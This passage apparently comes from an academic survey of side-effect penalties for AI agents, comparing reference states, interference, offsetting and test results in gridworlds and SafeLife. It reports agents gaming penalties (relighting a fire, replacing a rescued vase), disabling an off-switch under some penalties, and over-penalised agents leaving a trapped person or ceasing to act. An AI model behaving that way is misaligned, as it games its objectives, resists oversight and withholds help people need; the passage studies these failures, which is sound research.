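Sawant and Stensrud conclude that doctors should compare expected utilities instead. Putting extra weight on the size of harm also prevents the circle of switches. If a doctor switches only when the benefit b is more than (1 + λ)·h, where h is the harm, every switch raises expected utility, so a series of switches can never lead back to the start. But in this example benefit equals harm for every switch, so with any λ above zero the doctor keeps whichever option is already in use.

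### When every act risks some harm

Giving extra weight to harm can make it wrong to do almost anything. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that even a drive to buy milk may have enormous effects. It slightly delays other drivers, which can change when someone conceives a child and so which child is born. That person will affect many others, and some people will die in road accidents that would not otherwise have happened. The drive will also prevent other accidents. Nobody can foresee any of this, so there is no reason to expect more harm than benefit.

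Under the expected-value rule, these effects cancel out and the milk decides. Now suppose that the milk is worth 5 points, that the expected distant harms and benefits are 1,000 points each, and that harm counts only 1 per cent more than benefit. The drive then scores

5 + 1,000 − 1.01·1,000 = −5,

so it is better to stay at home. The more far-reaching the effects, the smaller the extra weight needed to reach this result.

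MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to rolling a pair of magic dice. You get a dollar for rolling, but the roll will either save someone's life or kill someone, depending on the result. On the usual view that harming is worse than failing to help, you should not roll. They argue that the same reasoning implies you should do as little as possible with your life. They consider this conclusion absurd and use it to challenge the usual view.

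They think the most promising way out is to deliberately try to improve the distant future. If the expected benefits are large enough, they outweigh the harms even when harms get extra weight, although this makes morality very demanding. An agent that follows the loss-only rule can't take this way out, because it gives no weight to benefits, however large.

Such an agent could avoid this problem by averaging over each person's possible outcomes before counting losses. If a drive is as likely to help each person as to hurt them by the same amount, their expected value stays the same and there is no loss to count. MacAskill and Mogensen consider a similar reply, that the drive is in everyone's interest beforehand, and don't find it convincing. It is also unclear how to apply averaging to people who will exist only if the drive takes place, since they have no value in the reference state. Averaging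 first also permits too much, because the agent would gamble with people's lives for a dollar as long as each person was as likely to be saved as killed.

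## Which state should losses be measured from?

An agent that counts only losses has to compare each outcome with a reference state. The simplest choice is the initial state, s₀. Researchers have also used two reference states based on doing nothing. The inaction reference is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The stepwise reference is the state the world would now be in if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing.

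In the shared kitchen, the initial state is usually the same as the state that would result from inaction. Everyone else waits until the cook has left, so if the cook did nothing, the kitchen would stay as it was unless food spoiled. The two states differ when other people or natural processes change things while the agent is at work.

### A burning house and a departing tenant

Suppose a house is worth 10 points to its owner, and a fire will destroy it unless the agent spends 1 point to save it. In a second case, if a tenant moves out, the tenant gains 8 points and the landlord loses 5, but the agent could lock the tenant in. All caring coefficients are 1. The table gives the total loss to the people affected.

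| Choice | Loss from the initial state | Loss from inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Save the house | 0 | 0 |
| Let it burn | 10 | 0 |
| Let the tenant go | 5 | 0 |
| Lock the tenant in | 0 | 8 |

If the agent measures losses from the state before the fire, it saves the house, because one point of effort prevents a loss of ten. If it measures them from inaction, it counts no loss to the owner, because the house would have burned anyway, and so it lets the house burn.

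In the tenant case, measuring from the initial state gives the worse answer. It counts the landlord's loss but not the tenant's gain, so the agent locks the door if doing so takes less than 5 points of effort. When losses are measured from inaction, locking the tenant in leaves him 8 points worse off than he would have been, so the agent doesn't lock the door. Most people would want the agent to save the house and let the tenant go, but neither reference state produces both results. The stepwise reference gives the same answers as inaction here because the agent makes only one decision.

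Giving gains a weight w relative to losses helps. An agent that measures from inaction then saves the house if 10·w is more than 1, and it doesn't lock the tenant in for any w up to 1, because 5·w is less than 8. Any w between 0.1 and 1 therefore saves the house and leaves the tenant free to go. An agent that measures from the initial state lets the tenant go only if 8·w is more than 5, so w has to be above 0.625. At w = 1, the reference state makes no difference.

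Measuring losses from the initial state leads to a rescue only if V(s₀) is 10. A state's value depends on what is expected to happen after it, so if the fire was already certain when the agent arrived and the owner couldn't stop it, V(s₀) would be 0 and letting the house burn would not count as a loss.

### Interference and offsetting

Locking the tenant in is an example of interference, in which an agent prevents something others would have done anyway and does so for a reason unrelated to its task. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues gave a formal test for it. They set the task's reward to zero, leaving only the extra reward for avoiding side effects. If any policy then scores higher than a default policy, such as doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

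In their smallest example, doing nothing takes the world from one state to a second, from which it can't return, but the agent can prevent the change. If the agent earns a bonus for the later tasks it could still complete, it gains by preventing the change whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ)·F(1),

where F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that the later task is to reach the first or the second state. With γ at 0.99, a probability of 1 per cent for the first state is enough.

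Measuring losses from the initial state can give an agent a reason to interfere, because a change can count as a loss no matter who caused it. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in their earlier work on reachability, using a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a certain square, which it can do equally fast with or without touching the sushi. When the penalty compared what the agent could still do with what it could do at the start, the agent took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. It left the sushi alone when the penalty was measured from either version of doing nothing.

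Measuring losses from inaction can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes the good it has done. In another test, a vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase keeps adding to the penalty. The agent takes the vase off, collects the reward and then puts the vase back to avoid further penalty.

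An agent that counts only people's losses can do the same. Suppose it earns a reward for putting out the house fire, and a builder would have gained 2 points from rebuilding the house. Measured from inaction, the rescue is a gain for the owner, which doesn't count, and a loss of 2 points for the builder. The agent will collect its reward and then relight the fire if doing so takes less than 2 points of effort. The builder then gets the work, and the owner is no worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

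The stepwise reference, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, prevents this. Once the fire is out, doing nothing would leave the owner with a house, so relighting the fire takes 10 points from the owner.

But the stepwise reference can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, nothing has broken by the end of that step. When the vase lands in a later step, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in that step, so the breakage isn't counted as a loss. Both groups therefore compare a forecast that includes the agent's last action with one that leaves it out. Each forecast assumes that the agent does nothing from then on.

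Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020 that forecasts don't solve the whole problem. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Because of the forecast, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so closing the door avoids no further penalty. A cook using this reference would likewise have no reason to close the fridge in the kitchen experiment. An agent that measures from inaction since the start closes the door, because the vase would have been safe if the agent had stayed at home.

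Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest measuring losses from the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start, and using the task's reward to prevent undesirable offsetting. For instance, a designer could reward the agent for every step at which the vase is intact, rather than for taking it off the belt. An agent whose reward depends on the house still standing would lose that reward if it relit the fire.

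### Three methods and their formulas

In the work on reachability, Krakovna and colleagues wrote the main penalties in a common form. If s is the current state and s* the reference state, the agent gets its task reward minus

β·Σ wᵢ·f( Vᵢ(s*) − Vᵢ(s) ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty, the wᵢ are weights and f determines which changes count. With f(d) = max(d, 0), only decreases in value count. With f(d) = |d|, increases count too. The loss-only rule uses the first version, with other people's value functions as the Vᵢ.

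For relative reachability, the value functions measure how easily the agent can get to each state x:

R(s; x) = max E[ γᴺ ],

where N is the number of steps it takes and the maximum is over all policies. The penalty is the average decrease over all the states:

(1/|S|)·Σ max( R(s*; x) − R(s; x), 0 ).

Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to the starting state. If a task requires something irreversible, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, the agent incurs the full penalty whatever else it does, so the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking a hundred vases as well. Averaging over many states makes the penalty grow with the damage.

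Attainable utility preservation uses a set of n auxiliary reward functions instead. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that the agent could collect under the i-th of these after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. In its 2019 form, the agent receives

R(s, a) − β·Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The division makes the penalty independent of the size of the auxiliary rewards. It also gives β an upper limit. When the agent finishes its task, it can no longer collect any auxiliary reward, so the fraction equals 1. If finishing is worth 1, the agent gets 1 − β, so it never finishes when β is above 1.

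This penalty applies to change in either direction, even though nobody minds an agent becoming more able to do what we want, because Turner and colleagues wanted to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch makes the agent more able to pursue every auxiliary reward, so a penalty on decreases alone wouldn't discourage this.

The comparison has to extend far enough ahead to detect the effect of disabling the off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is one point for every step the agent stays on, γ is 0.996, and the agent can disable the switch now or at the next step. Disabling it now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1 point, although shutdown would remove nearly all of them. A forecast in which the agent keeps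 doing nothing until shutdown shows the full difference.

This argument concerns the agent's own power and doesn't carry over to other people's value functions. Saving the house raises the owner's value by 10 compared with inaction, so penalising changes in either direction would discourage the rescue even if it took no effort. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that such penalties can prevent desirable changes.

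In the future-task method, the bonus for later tasks depends on whichever takes longer, the agent or the imaginary second agent that starts from the reference state:

β·D·Σ F(i)·E[ γ^max(Nᵢ, Nᵢ*) ].

Here F(i) is the probability of task i, while Nᵢ and Nᵢ* are the numbers of steps the two agents need to complete it. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Krakovna and colleagues proved in 2020 that this bonus creates no incentive to interfere if nothing in the environment is random. The second agent's step count can only reduce the bonus, so no policy can earn more than doing nothing, which keeps both agents in the same state.

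Alamdari and colleagues give the conditions under which this method coincides with their loss-only rule. The environment must be deterministic, rewards must not be discounted, and the reference must be the initial state. The agent's coefficient for its own reward must be 1, its coefficient for others must equal β, and each value function's probability must be the total probability of the tasks it represents. The value functions must also be the agent's own, calculated assuming it acts optimally.

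These conditions leave only a narrow case. Without discounting, a later task is worth 1 if the agent can ever complete it and 0 if it can't. Both methods then add up the probabilities of the tasks that were possible at the start and still are. If a cook leaves the salt on a high shelf, so that fetching it takes four more steps, neither method counts a loss as long as the agent can still reach it. The loss-only rule can count the extra steps as a loss, but only if its value functions take them into account.

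Chance events make the comparison harder. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should neither prevent this nor break the vase in the other cases. If the vase is worth 10 points, its expected value is 9 when the agent does nothing. An agent that blocks the person and then breaks the vase itself 10 per cent of the time also leaves an expected value of 9, so comparing averages shows no loss. Comparing case by case shows an expected loss of 0.9·0.1·10 = 0.9, because the vase would have survived in nine tenths of the cases in which the agent breaks it. A simulation can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues found it unclear how to do this in the real world.

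### Tests in gridworlds and SafeLife

In 2019, Turner and colleagues ran five small tests on variants of these penalties. Every penalty kept the agent from pushing a crate into a corner and bumping into a person. An agent without a penalty did both. The table shows the other three tests: leaving an off-switch alone, not putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and not blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

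| Reference state | Changes that count | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | Both directions | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Stepwise | Decreases only | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction | Both directions | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Inaction (relative reachability) | Decreases only | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Initial state | Both directions | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Failures on the vase and pallet tests depend on the reference state, as the definitions of offsetting and interference predict. The off-switch result for the initial state is less certain. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents left the switch alone under every penalty measured from the initial state. Turner and colleagues' agent did not spare the switch at their fixed β of 0.67, and they reported that it would do so only if β was above 1. The difference may arise because Krakovna and colleagues chose the best β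 for each test.

Relative reachability also passed the vase test without discounting. In that case, taking the vase off the belt makes no state unreachable, so there is no penalty to offset.

The future-task method did well on a similar set of tests. The agent took the sushi in every episode without a reference state, but never when inaction was the reference, and it still avoided the side effects in the other tests. When Krakovna and colleagues replaced the exact calculation with a neural network's estimates, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the reference and 0.05 times with it. In the hardest test, which had three boxes, it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent that received no bonus.

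All these worlds were tiny, and each was designed to expose a particular fault. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned points for building grey patterns or removing red cells, and any green cells it destroyed on the way did not affect its reward. A neural network trained on random exploration supplied a single auxiliary reward function.

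| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

They also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the initial state. On the first three tasks, where little changed on its own, it prevented side effects about as well or better. On the fourth, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. This fits the objection to measuring from the initial state, which is that the penalty also counts changes the agent didn't cause.

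The results don't settle which reference state is right, because the side-effect score itself compares the green cells with how they would have developed without the agent. An agent that saved a green pattern from destruction would score worse than one that let it die. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on the same levels used for training. When they made the penalty strong enough, the agent stopped moving.

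### A trapped person and a self-adjusting penalty

More recent work shows what a penalty measured from inaction does when somebody needs help. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, based their test on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their agent has to reach a goal, and it can smash any vats next to it. The penalty averages the negative changes over N random reward functions, using the stepwise reference:

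(1/N)·Σ |min( 0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) )|.

They chose this reference because it doesn't penalise the same action repeatedly and never penalises doing nothing. A separate helping term applies the same functions to the other person's position and counts gains as well as losses:

(1/N)·Σ ( Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, ∅) ).

The agent can learn that being trapped is bad because it also gets stuck if it walks into a vat.

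| Situation and measure | Task reward only | With penalty | With helping term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat in the way: vats left intact | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Person trapped on the shortest path: rescues | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Person trapped off the path: rescues | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

In the second row, the agent without a penalty rescued the person by accident, because it smashed the vat to take a shortcut. With the penalty, it went round the vat and left the person inside. The penalty treated smashing the vat as a loss but ignored leaving someone trapped, just as it ignored letting the house burn. Tong and colleagues got the agent to rescue people deliberately only by counting gains, even though the test was simple and the trapped person's need was obvious.

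Choosing the strength of the penalty is a separate problem, since too little has no effect and too much stops the agent from acting. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent is at work. After each action they observe a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, here 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and update the weight by

β_new = β + η·(ℓ − τ),

where τ is the rate of violations that the user will accept and η is the size of the adjustment. With τ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation raises β by 0.095 and every safe action lowers it by 0.005. The weight therefore stays level in the long run if one action in twenty is a violation.

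Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations won't exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations, as long as the agent becomes safe once β is high enough. This requires a safe default action and somebody who recognises violations when they happen. If letting the house burn counts as the violation, each fire raises β and makes the agent more likely to do nothing at the next one.

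### Is any reference state morally neutral?

A neutral reference state would let a designer count losses without first deciding who is entitled to what. The initial state isn't neutral, as the example of the student who locked up the shared pans showed. The state that would follow from inaction looks more promising, since it seems fair to hold an agent responsible only for what it changes. Krakovna and colleagues defend it for this reason. They accept that doing nothing can have bad results, but don't count those as side effects because the agent didn't cause them.

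That is already a disputed moral position, because it treats failing to help as different from doing harm. Under their formal test, locking the tenant in is interference, and so is saving the house unless firefighting is the agent's task. The test can't separate the two because it depends only on whether the agent departs from the default for the sake of something other than its task.

It is also unclear what doing nothing means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill anyway, so spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but find it hard to define one that doesn't depend on the task.

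How we define inaction can change whether an outcome counts as a loss, even when nobody is in danger. Suppose a robot has watered a family's plants every week for a year and then stops. If inaction means doing nothing this week, the plants' death is not a loss, because they would die in that case too. Krakovna and colleagues also mention Armstrong and Levinstein's definition, in which inaction means that nobody ever switched the agent on. The family would then probably have watered the plants themselves, so the plants' death is a loss. The second answer seems better because the family relies on the robot, but that reason concerns what the robot owes them.

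The stepwise reference also depends, oddly, on the length of a step. If a robot borrows a pan and returns it within one step, nobody loses anything. If taking the pan and returning it are separate steps, taking it can count as a loss, and returning it does not offset that loss.

Turner and colleagues describe the references as different assumptions about how the world comes to suit people's goals. Measuring from the initial state assumes that things are already arranged well. Measuring from inaction assumes that processes already under way will arrange them well, and measuring from the stepwise reference assumes that people keep rearranging them in response to what the agent does. This comparison is more useful because a designer can check the assumptions. The first may fit a tidy kitchen, and the second fits a tenant packing his boxes but not a burning house.

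Losses could also be measured from what would have happened if a person had been in charge. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human. The reference is the expected performance of an agent that always hands over its decisions. Kosoy proposed it for judging performance, but a designer could also measure people's losses from it. A sensible person would save the house and let the tenant go, so both of the agent's bad choices would count as losses. If the landlord is in charge, however, the door may be locked in the reference state, and letting the tenant out would then count as a loss to the landlord.
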